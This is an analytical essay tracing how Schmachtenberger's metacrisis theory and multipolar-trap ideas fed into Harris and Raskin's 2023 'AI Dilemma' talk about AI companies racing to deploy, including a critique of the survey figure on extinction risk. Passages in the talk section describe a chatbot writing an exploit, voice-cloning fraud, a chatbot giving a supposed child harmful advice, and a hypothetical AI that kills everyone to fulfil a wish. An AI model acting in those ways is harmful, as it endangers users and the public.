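# How metacrisis framing entered mainstream AI risk discourse in 2023

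## The ideas and people before 2023

The metacrisis is the claim that many global risks (ecological, nuclear, technological) share a few underlying causes and cannot be solved one at a time. Daniel Schmachtenberger, an American speaker and writer on the future of civilization, popularized the term through long recorded interviews. Part of his theory is that rivals damage their common interest because any one of them that stopped alone would lose out. In 2023 large audiences heard a similar argument about artificial intelligence, called the race argument. According to this argument, competition leads AI developers to cut safety, and only coordination helps because no single developer can stop the competition. The ideas behind the race argument are older than the public debate about AI, and the oldest is a simple game.

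### The multipolar trap

A multipolar trap is a situation in which each competitor does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had coordinated. For example, suppose two AI companies each have a new model ready. Each can test its model thoroughly or rush it out, and neither can control what the other does. The points below represent whatever a company cares about, such as revenue, reputation and its own losses if the product fails.

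| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Company A does not know what B will do, so it considers both cases. If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by rushing. Rushing gets A one more point either way, so A rushes without needing to guess B's plans. B faces the same numbers and makes the same choice. Both get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had tested.

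Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Once both companies are rushing, a company that goes back to testing alone drops from 2 points to 1. Promises don't help much, because a company that believes its rival's promise to test can still gain a point by breaking its own. An enforced penalty of more than one point for rushing would make testing the better choice for both. Other payoffs can give other results. The table also leaves out everyone except the two companies' shareholders and employees, so if a badly tested model harms the public, rushing does more harm than the points show.

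Schmachtenberger uses the term broadly. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, a podcast conversation with the former executive Jim Rutt, he describes it as a generalisation of arms races, races to the bottom and the tragedy of the commons (the overuse of a resource that nobody owns). Somebody finds a move that is very good for them in the short run but bad for everyone in the long run, and the others must copy it or lose. His examples include factories that dump waste in a river, loggers who cut trees because another logger would otherwise take them, and countries that build AI weapons because another country has begun. In these cases, unlike in the two-company game, the advantage comes at once and the harm comes later.

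### Moloch

Multipolar traps are also called Moloch, after the god to whom people sacrificed children in return for victory in war. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes on reasoning, economics and AI, personified them this way in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. He took the figure from a poem in which Allen Ginsberg blames Moloch for the miseries of industrial civilization. Alexander wanted to know what sort of thing could be responsible for a state of affairs that everybody hates.

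He answers with fourteen cases, from arms races to scientific journals. In one, a factory owner who would like to pay better wages cannot, because cheaper rivals would put him out of business. In another, rats on a crowded island give up art to spend more time looking for food, since the rats that keep making art leave fewer descendants. In each case, competitors want more of one thing and get a chance to gain it by giving up something else of value. Those who take the chance do well, and the rest must follow or disappear. In the end, the competitors are in roughly the same position relative to each other, but they have lost what they gave up. In the two-company game, the companies give up testing and finish level, as they would have done anyway, but with 2 points each instead of 3.

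Alexander talks about the system as if it were a demon with a will in order to make plain that it has none. He imagines a country where every citizen must take electric shocks for eight hours a day and help kill anyone who refuses or objects. Everyone, including the leaders, hates the rule but obeys it for fear of the others. The solution is trivial to someone looking from outside, since everyone could stop at once, but no one inside can safely stop first.

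The essay gives four reasons why competition has not already destroyed everything people value: spare resources, physical limits, the need of companies and politicians to please customers and voters, and coordination through laws and customs. Alexander expects technology to weaken most of these. A machine that replaces workers, for instance, also removes an employer's reason to treat workers well. He thinks an AI with the wrong goal would be the last trap, but he hopes for one that shares human values, which could be powerful enough to end the competition for good. In the race argument, people have to do the coordinating themselves, without such an AI.

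One reply to Alexander's pessimism, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* on the blog Nintil, objects that he seems to assume wholly selfish behaviour, and argues that the outlook improves a good deal if people are only 95% selfish. This is a fair point about villages, professions and other groups in which many people each care a little and can shun a cheat, but it is weaker for the two companies. With the payoffs above, testing becomes the better choice only if a company values its rival's points more than half as much as its own, and few firms do.

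### Schmachtenberger's theory of the metacrisis

Schmachtenberger probably took the idea of the trap from Alexander. *Metacrisis*, a Substack essay on the history of the word, calls the influence likely and points to a 2020 video in which Schmachtenberger refers to Moloch. He added a claim about scale. Alexander's cases can be large or small, but Schmachtenberger wants to explain why so many dangers now threaten the whole world at once.

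His key term is *generator function*, meaning an underlying cause that keeps producing new risks. If the cause remains, work on any single danger gives only a short respite before the next one arrives. *Critical Factors*, Civilization Emerging's notes on his theory, says that radical investment might slow each risk individually, but that the risks remain inevitable while the generator functions last.

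The version that matters most for what followed has three of them. It appears in the notes to *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode in which Schmachtenberger set out the theory for the audience of Tristan Harris, a critic of social media.

- **Rivalrous dynamics** are contests in which one side gets ahead at the expense of another side or of something they share. The race between the two companies belongs here, as do arms races between states.
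- **The consumption of what we depend on**, which Schmachtenberger calls the subsuming of our substrate, covers damage to the living world and also to human attention. On The Jim Rutt Show he contrasts things that repair themselves with things that do not. A burnt forest grows back and a burnt house stays burnt, and people keep turning forests into houses.
- **Exponential technology** is technology that helps to make better versions of itself, so that its power grows faster and faster.

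The theory depends on how these causes combine, which Schmachtenberger explains to Rutt with lions and gazelles. A lion born slightly faster catches the slowest gazelles, the faster gazelles breed, and over many generations the two species stay roughly matched. Humans can invent a better weapon or a bigger fishing net in a few years, which gives their prey no time to adapt, but rivals can copy the invention. Each new advantage spreads, everyone becomes more powerful, and the contest begins again at a higher level, with some damage to bystanders or to nature in every round. The damage grows on a planet of fixed size. His short written statement, Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, concludes that rivalrous games multiplied by exponential technology "self terminate". He thinks nobody can take the technology back, so he concludes that the rivalry has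 to end.

The argument assumes that more power leads to more damage, which is doubtful. People also use technology to clean up, give warning and defend themselves, and the argument works only if harm outpaces all of that. Schmachtenberger replies that working out every long-term side effect of an invention takes vastly more effort than making it. That is a reason to expect trouble from new technology, but it falls well short of showing that collapse is certain, which is what he usually claims.

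The list of generator functions also varies, though rivalry and the consumption of what we depend on appear in all three versions. Civilization Emerging has only these two and treats exponential technology as a multiplier of rivalry. On The Jim Rutt Show there are three again, but the third is that breaking things is easier than building them. There he also says he could prove that his set is complete, so that every catastrophic risk would follow from it, but that the proof would take longer than the conversation allowed. A complete set should have the same members each time, so it is safer to read the generator functions as a useful way of grouping causes.

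Rutt pressed Schmachtenberger on whether ordinary reform might be enough. Governments could tax carbon, limit the influence of money on politics, and put a tariff on goods from countries that refuse to join in. Schmachtenberger answered that this was formally impossible. He said that companies that lose money because of a law will pay to have it changed or move abroad, and that states are in a multipolar trap, where a country that restrains itself loses ground to those that do not, as in AI arms races. Other countries could also keep trading with a country under the tariff. These are serious obstacles, but a tariff that only some countries impose still has some effect, and his examples show that reform is hard without showing that it cannot succeed. Much of the later disagreement about AI policy is also about whether reform is impossible or only hard.

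Schmachtenberger thinks the world is heading towards two bad *attractors*, a term from the study of dynamic systems for states towards which a system tends to move. The first is chaos, the social breakdown that follows when institutions cannot control dangerous technology. The second is oppression, the authoritarian control that a frightened society may accept to prevent that breakdown. The Center for Humane Technology illustrates chaos with the failure of Western regulators to check markets, and oppression with China's digital authoritarianism. Each looks like the cure for the other. If a small group could release an engineered organism and threatened to do so whenever the police approached, ordinary law could not restrain it, and Schmachtenberger sees total surveillance as the obvious response. He expects that response to fail too, because tightly controlled societies innovate too slowly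 to keep up.

The third attractor is his name for a future that avoids both dangers. The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1* (2022), which presents two long conversations with him, leaves it as an open question. The 2021 podcast notes go further and assign the task to an educated public with humane technology and the capacity for a new cultural enlightenment. Even so, the third attractor remains much vaguer than the two dangers, and a listener could understand the trap clearly but have very little idea what to do about it.

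*Metacrisis* describes several other writers who use "metacrisis" mainly to mean a crisis of liberalism, education or the human psyche. Here the word always has Schmachtenberger's meaning.

### The people, and the winter of 2022–23

Schmachtenberger is a founding member of the Consilience Project, which publishes social theory on global problems, and a co-founder of the supplement company Neurohacker Collective. He had an audience before 2023 but did not consider his subject popular. In the summer of 2022, on Neurohacker Collective's *Homegrown Humans*, he said that a "pretty small number of people" treated existential risk and the state of the world as a single conversation. He had noticed more interest from the heads of institutions since Donald Trump's election and the pandemic. On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, he had already summarized his argument for a general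 audience, saying that people handle rivalry much as they did in the Stone Age, but now with exponential technology.

Tristan Harris is a former Google design ethicist known for criticising social media, especially in the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Aza Raskin is a designer who invented infinite scroll, the feature that keeps adding new material to the bottom of a page. They co-founded the non-profit Center for Humane Technology and host its podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*. Their audience was large and already distrusted technology companies. Liv Boeree is a British former professional poker player with a physics degree. She makes videos about science, game theory and risk, and is skilled at explaining games.

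OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and the next day Microsoft presented a new version of its search engine Bing, built on OpenAI's technology. Harris says he turned to AI that same winter. He recalls in The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026) that people inside the AI laboratories telephoned him and Raskin in January 2023.

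The launches meant that the two-company game could be applied to two famous companies, but they do not by themselves prove that it describes those companies correctly. One would expect a fast launch both from firms that skip tests under pressure and from firms that already had a nearly finished product. To tell these apart, one needs to know what testing the companies did and what they would have done without a rival.

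### A word, a theory and an argument

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects a cause, a responsible party and a remedy. One journalist might present Google's launch of Bard as a bad decision by its executives, for which the remedy is better executives. Another might present it as a move in a race, where any executive would have felt the same pressure and the remedy is a rule that binds all the companies. A third might present it as part of a contest between America and China and conclude that Google should hurry. All three can report the same facts. The race argument is the second of these frames, with competition as the cause and coordination as the remedy.

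Three things could have spread from Schmachtenberger's circle to the public, each leaving different traces: the word "metacrisis", the full theory, and the race argument. The word is easy to search for, but a person can repeat it without knowing the theory, or mean something else by it. A speaker is using the full theory only if they trace AI and other global risks to shared generator functions and say that nobody can solve these risks one at a time. References to the two bad attractors and the third are further signs of the theory. Someone can accept the race argument without having heard of Schmachtenberger, and while believing that climate change and nuclear weapons have separate causes.

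The race argument also had other sources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed races between AI developers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Alexander's essay draws on, and AI governance researchers had treated coordination failures as a central problem for years. A senator or newsreader who described an AI race in 2023 could have picked up the idea from any of these, or from watching Google and Microsoft. Tracing it to Schmachtenberger requires more specific evidence, such as an acknowledgment of his influence, his distinctive vocabulary or a record of personal contact. The notes to the 2021 episode provide such a record for Harris, describing Schmachtenberger as his "friend and mentor".

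## How metacrisis ideas reached the Center for Humane Technology

Harris and Schmachtenberger had known each other for years before the 2021 podcast episode. Schmachtenberger interviewed Harris for a podcast called Collective Insights, probably in 2018, since Harris says Facebook's new mission, adopted in 2017, dates from the year before. In the transcript, Civilization Emerging's *How Social Media and Ai Hijack Your Brain*, Schmachtenberger introduces Harris as a very good friend and says they have been discussing these subjects for a couple of years, which puts the start of their conversations at about 2016. Harris was then campaigning against addictive apps, and he already had an argument about a race.

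### Harris's arms race for attention

In *Making Technology Less Manipulative*, a talk at Stanford University, Harris (2017) argued that human brains are no match for the engineers and companies whose apps demand attention all day. He explained the problem more fully to Schmachtenberger. Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat sell their users' attention to advertisers, so they earn more the longer people stay. Because attention is finite and the companies compete for it, each has to use more aggressive methods to keep its share. They use endless feeds, autoplaying videos, and emails telling users that a friend has tagged them in a photo. Harris called this an arms race and a "race to the bottom of the brainstem". He thought that if Facebook showed people a more complicated picture of the world, in which others disagree with them, it would lose their time to its competitors.

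This is a multipolar trap, although it isn't called one. A company that treats its users better is at a disadvantage, and together the companies damage the public's ability to agree on facts, which everyone needs. Harris had worried about attention since 2012 or 2013, when he was at Google, so he did not get that concern from Schmachtenberger. The origin of the arms race idea is less clear, because the two men had been talking for about two years by the time of the interview.

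Harris credited Schmachtenberger with one part of the argument. When Schmachtenberger asked what personalised feeds do to people's ability to make sense of the world, Harris answered that sense-making becomes completely fractured, and added, "I learned a lot of this speaking with you, Daniel". Schmachtenberger then said that technology makes human choices more powerful while damaging the information people need to choose well.

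By July 2019 Harris was using similar language himself. In *Ethical Design of Humane Technology with Tristan Harris*, a conversation with the podcaster Kent Bye at a camp for developers of decentralized software, he said that technology should support good "sense-making and choice-making". He also compared society to a car whose steering wheel responds four years later than its accelerator, and called this a "self-terminating system". Schmachtenberger uses almost the same expression for a civilization that destroys itself.

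Other people also influenced Harris. He took the contrast behind the car comparison from the biologist E. O. Wilson, whom he quoted as saying that humanity has Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology. "Sense-making" was also a common word among Schmachtenberger's acquaintances. The page for the Collective Insights interview, for example, links to Jordan Greenhall's article *The War on Sensemaking*.

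In 2019 Harris still had a much smaller remedy in mind than Schmachtenberger did. He told Bye that about a thousand people would have to change what they were doing: a few hundred managers, designers and executives at about five companies, perhaps a dozen important regulators, and the people building alternatives. He contrasted this with climate change, where hundreds of countries and thousands of companies have to act. He had some reason for optimism because Apple, Google, Facebook and Instagram had recently responded to public pressure by adding features to curb overuse, though he considered these only baby steps.

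Near the end of the interview, he also worried about a larger trap, in which countries that freely use personal data to predict things like cancer or war would outcompete countries that hold back. He had no answer, and he called it a question about a kind of power nobody had held before.

### The episode of June 2021

Harris and Raskin's podcast had already covered addiction, disinformation, polarization and climate change. In its notes to the new episode, the Center for Humane Technology suggested that many of these problems might be symptoms of a single "meta-crisis", and gave two examples of what happens when people treat them separately. If a government stops people from poaching elephants but leaves the poachers hungry, they may hunt a species that is even closer to extinction. Fact-checking meant to fight misinformation may make a platform's users more polarized. The episode offered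 a new form of coordination among the world's countries as an answer.

The examples show that a narrow remedy can backfire, but not that it always will. A government that paid for both rangers and food might save the elephants without solving any larger problem.

Schmachtenberger bases his case for worldwide coordination on history. Before the Second World War, a society could collapse without bringing down the rest of humanity. The atomic bomb changed that, and the superpowers responded with what the Center calls the Bretton Woods order. The name comes from the 1944 conference at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, where the Allies agreed on rules for international money. Schmachtenberger's version of the order also includes the United Nations and mutually assured destruction, the threat that a country that starts a nuclear war will itself be destroyed. He thinks this order no longer works because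 more countries have nuclear weapons, non-state groups can obtain other catastrophic weapons, and humanity is reaching the limits of what the planet can bear. Each of these does weaken the old arrangement. For instance, the threat of retaliation does little to deter a group with no territory, and it cannot prevent a shortage of fresh water.

Schmachtenberger may also have learned from Harris. In the 2018 interview, Harris described attention as a finite environment that nobody had thought of conserving, and the notes list damage to attention as an example of Schmachtenberger's second generator function. But the Center wrote the notes, so the example may be the Center's rather than his.

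The Center clearly meant its audience to study the theory. It said the episode contained "key frames we look forward to using in future episodes" and urged people to listen to both the edited version and the full recording, also available as Civilization Emerging's *What's Really Driving Global Problems in the World Today?*. It then started an online podcast club to discuss the episode, with live questions to the guest and small-group discussions. Civilization Emerging's *YUA Podcast Club*, a follow-up conversation for the club, featured Schmachtenberger, Harris and the podcast's executive producer, Stephanie Lepp. The Jordan Harbinger Show later linked to the episode alongside its own interview with Harris.

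In late 2021 Harris and Schmachtenberger appeared together on The Joe Rogan Experience, one of the most popular podcasts in the United States. Civilization Emerging's *Tristan Harris & Daniel Schmachtenberger* lists the conversation as episode 1736. The appearance put their partnership on public record more than a year before the Center's best-known talk on AI. The promise in the notes is more useful as evidence of influence than a friendship or a joint appearance, because it specifies in advance which ideas to look for.

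### What the 2023 talk kept and dropped

In March 2023 Harris and Raskin gave "The AI Dilemma", a talk about AI companies caught in a race to release their products. The table compares the talk with the 2021 podcast notes.

| Part of the theory | Podcast notes, June 2021 | Talk, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Arms races and the tragedy of the commons | A race that no single player can stop |
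| Self-improving technology | Technology that makes better versions of itself | "AI makes stronger AI" |
| Generator functions | Three causes of existential risk | Raskin uses the phrase once, about social media |
| Bretton Woods | An order that no longer manages the risks | An example to follow |
| Metacrisis | Many problems may be symptoms of one | Word absent |
| Ecological limits | Damage to the biosphere, planetary boundaries | Absent |
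| Two attractors | Oppression and chaos | Absent |
| Self-termination | Certain if a civilization leaves the three causes alone | Absent, but an uncoordinated race "will end in tragedy" |

The talk also doesn't include the word "Moloch", but neither do the 2021 notes, so Harris and Raskin did not drop it between the two. The published transcript ends before the audience's questions, and somebody may have used "Moloch" or "metacrisis" during that part.

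Two of the omissions are only partial. Raskin jokes about an AI that learns to fish and then fishes every fish to extinction, which is close to Schmachtenberger's example of the bigger fishing net. Otherwise, nature appears mainly as something AI might help to repair. The claim about self-termination remains in a weaker form. In both versions, disaster follows only if people fail to act, but a "tragedy" could be much less than the end of civilization, and Harris gives the breakdown caused by social media as an example of one that has already happened.

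Harris and Raskin probably left out the rest because they did not need it to argue for a slower public release of large language models. A listener could support that without believing that forests, fisheries and nuclear weapons belong to the same problem. Leaving it out also made the talk easier to defend, because the omitted parts include those Schmachtenberger had the most trouble proving.

### What came from Schmachtenberger

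A similarity between the notes and the talk is good evidence of influence only if Harris and Raskin are unlikely to have found the idea elsewhere. The talk's central idea, a race that no single player can stop, doesn't meet this condition. Harris had been describing an arms race for attention since at least 2018, and Raskin traces the idea to their work on social media when he says in the talk that *The Social Dilemma* was really about such a race. Schmachtenberger may have helped Harris sharpen the idea in their early conversations, but anyone who has watched companies compete could have reached it without him.

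Raskin's claim about self-improving technology is weak evidence too. AI researchers had discussed self-improving machines for decades, and Raskin mentions their fear of an AI that begins to improve itself. He supports his claim with recent research, including a system that generated text, picked out the examples that improved its performance and trained on those. That research could alarm a reader who had no theory of civilization.

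The phrase "generator functions" is much better evidence. Raskin uses it without explanation, as people do with familiar terms. He also uses it to make Schmachtenberger's point, saying that anyone who tries to solve addiction, disinformation and mental health problems one by one is playing "whack-a-mole" and will never reach the generator functions. The phrase is rare outside Schmachtenberger's circle, and the Center had taught it to its audience as one of his ideas less than two years earlier.

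The references to Bretton Woods are nearly as telling. People who want an international agreement on AI usually compare it to the treaties on nuclear weapons. Harris mentions those treaties, but he also says the United Nations and Bretton Woods created a "positive sum world" in which countries would not go to war with each other, and Raskin later mentions the two together again. Bretton Woods was a conference about exchange rates, so it is an odd reference in a talk about dangerous technology unless the speaker has learned to use the name for the whole post-war order.

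Harris and Raskin, however, draw the opposite lesson from the Bretton Woods order. Schmachtenberger thinks it has stopped working, so humanity needs something new. In the talk, they present it as proof that people can recognize a danger in time. Harris does admit that AI will be harder to control than the bomb, since building a bomb takes uranium and a state that can afford it, while AI is more like calculus, which is available to everyone. This is close to Schmachtenberger's reason for thinking that the old order has failed, but Harris draws a more hopeful conclusion from it.

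Schmachtenberger was therefore almost certainly the source of a phrase in the talk and its model of coordination, and probably also of its habit of looking for one cause behind several problems. His influence on the talk was smaller than his friendship with Harris might suggest. Raskin used the phrase more narrowly than Schmachtenberger does, when discussing the harms of social media. The speakers made the race argument, but neither presented the full theory of the metacrisis or traced AI, climate change and nuclear weapons to a shared cause.

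### The two attractors in 2025

On 9 April 2025, Harris returned to part of what he and Raskin had left out two years earlier. In *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, a talk at the TED conference in Vancouver, he said AI could go wrong in two opposite ways, depending on who gets its power. If developers "let it rip" and give powerful models to everyone, the benefits spread widely, but so do deepfakes, hacking tools and dangerous knowledge of biology. "We call this endgame attractor chaos", he said. People may respond by trying to "lock it down" and leave AI to a few regulated players, who could then gain more wealth and power than anyone can be trusted with. He called that outcome dystopia and recommended a "narrow path" between the two "where power is matched with responsibility at every level".

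The two dangers closely resemble Schmachtenberger's two attractors. One has the same name, the other differs only in wording, and in both versions people run into the second while trying to escape the first. The general pattern is not unique to Schmachtenberger; the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, for example, had written a book about the narrow corridor between a state that is too weak and one that is too strong. But they do not call the two sides attractors, and Harris had discussed attractors of chaos and oppression with Schmachtenberger on his own podcast.

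*The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025), the edited text of the talk that the Center published, drops the word and calls chaos a "probable outcome" instead. A search of only the published text for Schmachtenberger's vocabulary would miss the clearest sign of his influence. At the end, Harris thanks several people, including Liv Boeree, for their background help but does not name Schmachtenberger. This omission is only weak evidence against his influence, since the thanks are for help with this talk and Harris had known the idea since at least 2021.

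Harris changed the idea. The 2021 notes describe oppression by the state, but in 2025 he was at least as worried about companies and their chief executives. His narrow path is more practical than the third attractor. He proposed restricting AI companions for children and making developers legally liable for the harm their products do, both to prevent chaos, and he wanted limits on surveillance and better protection for whistleblowers to prevent dystopia. A year later, he was still asking how to avoid both the misuse of AI and the concentration of power when he spoke to Nate Hagens on The Great Simplification. He wanted countries to agree on red lines instead of racing towards an AI that nobody can control.

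Harris's account of how the race could end is less convincing. He told the TED audience that companies race because each thinks someone else will build the technology anyway. If everyone understood that the current path is insane, and knew that everyone else understood it too, he argued, the rational choice would be to coordinate. In the two-company game this is not enough, because both companies already know they would be better off if both tested. Understanding the danger changes their choice only if they learn that rushing will harm them more than they had assumed. If most of the harm falls on the public, a company can fully understand the danger and still gain by rushing. Public alarm might then help by leading to a law with penalties. Harris comes closer to this view in the edited text, where he notes that the nuclear test ban also needed mutual monitoring and enforcement.

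The test ban was one of his three examples of successful coordination, along with restraint in editing the genes of human embryos and the treaty protecting the ozone layer. He chose them to show that a race is not inevitable, and in the edited text he concedes that AI is much harder. But the examples fit poorly with the idea of a metacrisis. Governments treated ozone depletion as a separate problem and addressed it with a treaty on particular chemicals, while states and companies remained as competitive as before. That treaty worked, although Schmachtenberger could correctly reply that new dangers kept emerging in the meantime.

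## The AI Dilemma talk

Harris and Raskin gave "The AI Dilemma" in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. The Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) describes the event as a private gathering of leading technologists and decision-makers who could influence the future of large language models. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced them. Raskin began by showing a music video he had made with AI and recalling how, in January 2022, he had tried to explain to reporters how a new program drew pictures from written descriptions. The reporters nodded along and then asked which database the pictures came from. He compared their minds to a rubber band that stretches around a new idea and snaps back, and warned the audience that the same would happen to them.

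Both speakers thought AI had benefits. Raskin was using it to study animal communication, and he had made himself a Spanish tutor with ChatGPT in about 15 minutes. But they objected to how companies were releasing AI.

### The telephone call and the aeroplane

Harris said he felt as if it were 1944 and Robert Oppenheimer had called him from inside the Manhattan Project to say that the world was about to change, that the change was happening in a dangerous way, and that he needed outside help. Oppenheimer represented a large number of worried people, many of them in the AI industry. Neither speaker was known for building language models, so much of their authority came from these people, whom they did not name.

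The Manhattan Project is an awkward comparison for people who want to stop a race, because it shows that a race can continue after the rival is no longer a threat. The project began because scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but the Americans carried on.

Harris then said that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. He asked the audience whether they would board an aeroplane if half of the engineers who made it gave it a 10% chance of crashing, and said that companies were rapidly loading humanity onto that plane. The comparison makes a 10% risk feel intolerable. It also raises the question of consent, since an ordinary passenger can choose not to board.

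### Three rules and two contacts

Raskin explained the hurry with three rules of technology:

1. A new technology brings new responsibilities. Nobody needed a legal right to privacy until cheap cameras came onto the market, and the lawyer Louis Brandeis had to work one out almost from scratch.
2. If the technology gives people power, it starts a race.
3. If the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, and no single player can stop it.

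The last rule is too general, since buyers everywhere gained when manufacturers raced to make cheaper solar panels. A race tends to end badly when the winning move causes harm that falls on others, such as the loss of public safety in the two-company game.

The speakers' only worked example of such a tragedy was social media, which they called humanity's "first contact" with AI. It used a simple AI that chose the next photo or video to keep a person scrolling. Harris blamed this AI for addiction, shortened attention spans, polarization, fake news and the breakdown of democracy, although the engineers had intended none of this. He said humanity lost this first contact. The second contact was generative AI, which makes new text, images and sound instead of selecting existing ones.

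Harris presented social media's role in all of these harms as settled, but researchers still disagree about how much it contributed to several of them. His point about timing, which depends less on the exact list, is that by the time people understood the problems, news organizations, election campaigns and teenagers' friendships already relied on the platforms, which made the platforms hard to regulate. He called this entanglement. If he is right, delaying a release is more useful than correcting it afterwards, and this is the talk's best argument for what the speakers went on to request.

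### The race to deploy

Raskin traced the new systems to the transformer, a 2017 design that can treat images, sound, DNA and computer code as kinds of language. Researchers working on each of these had once used separate textbooks, but now an advance in one field could help all the others. He and Harris called the new systems "Gollem-class" AIs, after the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life with abilities its maker did not put there.

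They gave many examples of such abilities. Some models suddenly learned arithmetic as they grew larger. One could answer questions in Persian although its developers had trained it to answer them only in English. Raskin also said that GPT was almost as good as a nine-year-old at working out what other people are thinking, and that researchers had noticed this only a month earlier. That claim is doubtful, because a model can pass a child's test because it has read similar tests. Even if the claim is wrong, developers who don't know what their model can do cannot know that it is safe to release.

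Other examples involved hacking and fraud. Raskin had given GPT some code from an email server, and it found a weakness and wrote a working program to exploit it. A different system could imitate a voice after hearing three seconds of it, so a fraudster might call a child, record a few words and then call the parents in the child's voice. Raskin also predicted that 2024 would be "the last human election". He meant that the side with more computing power would win later elections, because AI would write the messages, test them on the whole population and run bots that befriended voters over several years. The first American presidential election that can test this prediction is in 2028.

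Harris called AI "an arms race to strengthen every other arms race". People competing to make biological weapons, for example, could use AI to speed up their work. Here the talk comes closest to Schmachtenberger's theory that technology multiplies rivalry. But defenders can use the same tools to find weaknesses and design vaccines, and the speakers did not ask which side would gain more.

The companies were racing to deploy. By Harris's figures, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half years and ChatGPT two months. Microsoft had just put its chatbot into the Windows 11 taskbar. The companies were also in a race to intimacy, competing to supply the chatbot that a person confides in most. Harris mentioned Replika, which sells artificial friends. Raskin imagined a program called AlphaPersuade that would practise persuasion against itself, as Google's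 AlphaGo had practised the board game Go, until it was better than any human.

The speakers' most concrete example was Snapchat, which had added a chatbot called My AI at the top of users' friends lists. On the day of the talk, Raskin had pretended to be a 13-year-old girl who was going on a trip with a man 18 years older and planned to have sex for the first time. The chatbot reminded her to practise safe sex and suggested candles or music.

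The Snapchat example is good evidence that the company released a product without testing it properly, but weaker evidence of why. Harris said that Snapchat did so because it would otherwise lose to companies that did the same. He cited no executive or document as support, and a careless company with no rivals might have made the same mistake.

### From rogue machines to competition

Harris said the talk was about the race among a handful of companies to push AI systems into the world. Raskin said the older story about dangerous AI was a real concern but not their subject. In that story, a machine becomes smarter than people, begins to improve itself and grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. Harris called this scenario the "AGI apocalypse", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most things a human can. In Raskin's example, somebody asks to become the richest person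 in the world, so the AI kills everyone else. Harris later set aside chatbots, bias, AI art, deepfakes and job losses as well, although he and Raskin had just spent several minutes on deepfakes.

With this change, a listener no longer needs to believe in superhuman machines to see a danger, because an AI no smarter than existing ones could do serious damage if companies released it too early. The remedy becomes an agreement or a law to address the race, rather than research into giving a machine the right goals. The companies also receive less blame. Harris said that they were in the race "not because they want to be", and Raskin added that he did not mean this in an adversarial way, so an executive in the audience could agree with the whole argument without admitting to bad intentions.

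The opening statistic concerns extinction through loss of control, an older worry that is very close to the apocalypse the speakers set aside. Harris repeated the statistic near the end. He could have connected this risk to the race between companies, because a company in a hurry is more likely to build something it cannot control. Instead, the talk uses fear of a rogue machine to make people worry about the race.

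The mild view of the companies has critics inside the industry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* and a Czech news report, Geoffrey Irving, a researcher who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thought this was too little. He said that the companies exaggerate how far this is a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally.

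Irving is right that a company in the two-company game can test alone, though it gets 1 point instead of 2. Its rival can still keep rushing, as Harris says. Whether one company's restraint would be useless depends on how much the others rely on copying it.

### Half of AI researchers

The statistic comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some of them incomplete, which is a response rate of 17%. Three of its questions resemble Harris's claim:

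- **An extremely bad outcome.** Respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and 48% of respondents gave it at least 10%.
- **Extinction or disempowerment from AI.** The question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median was 5%.
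- **The same outcome through human inability to control AI.** The median was 10%.

The question about inability to control AI matches Harris's wording. In *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, a fact-check for the website Warp News, Mathias Sundin found that 162 people answered the question and 81 of them, exactly half, gave at least 10%. Harris's "half of AI researchers" was therefore half of 162 conference authors. He also left out disempowerment, and so presented people who feared a permanent loss of human power more than extinction as expecting extinction.

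Sundin divided 162 by 4,271 and reported a response rate of 4%, which is misleading because most of the people counted as not responding had never seen the question. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explained in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* that most questions go to a random subset of respondents. In the 2023 survey, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, on average. The small number of answers does make the result less precise, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way for a random sample of 162 (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 0.077).

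A more serious problem is that the answers are inconsistent. Extinction caused by a failure to control AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general, yet its median estimate was twice as high. AI Impacts suggests that this may be chance, since different people answered the two questions, or that people find a specific scenario more probable than a general one. Sundin objects that Harris and others chose the question with the higher median. However, the choice made little difference to the number they used, because 48% of the 559 people who answered the question about extremely bad outcomes gave a probability of at least 10%.

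The talk left out the hopeful answers. On that same question, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. On average, respondents gave a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), published the day before the talk, showed every respondent's answer.

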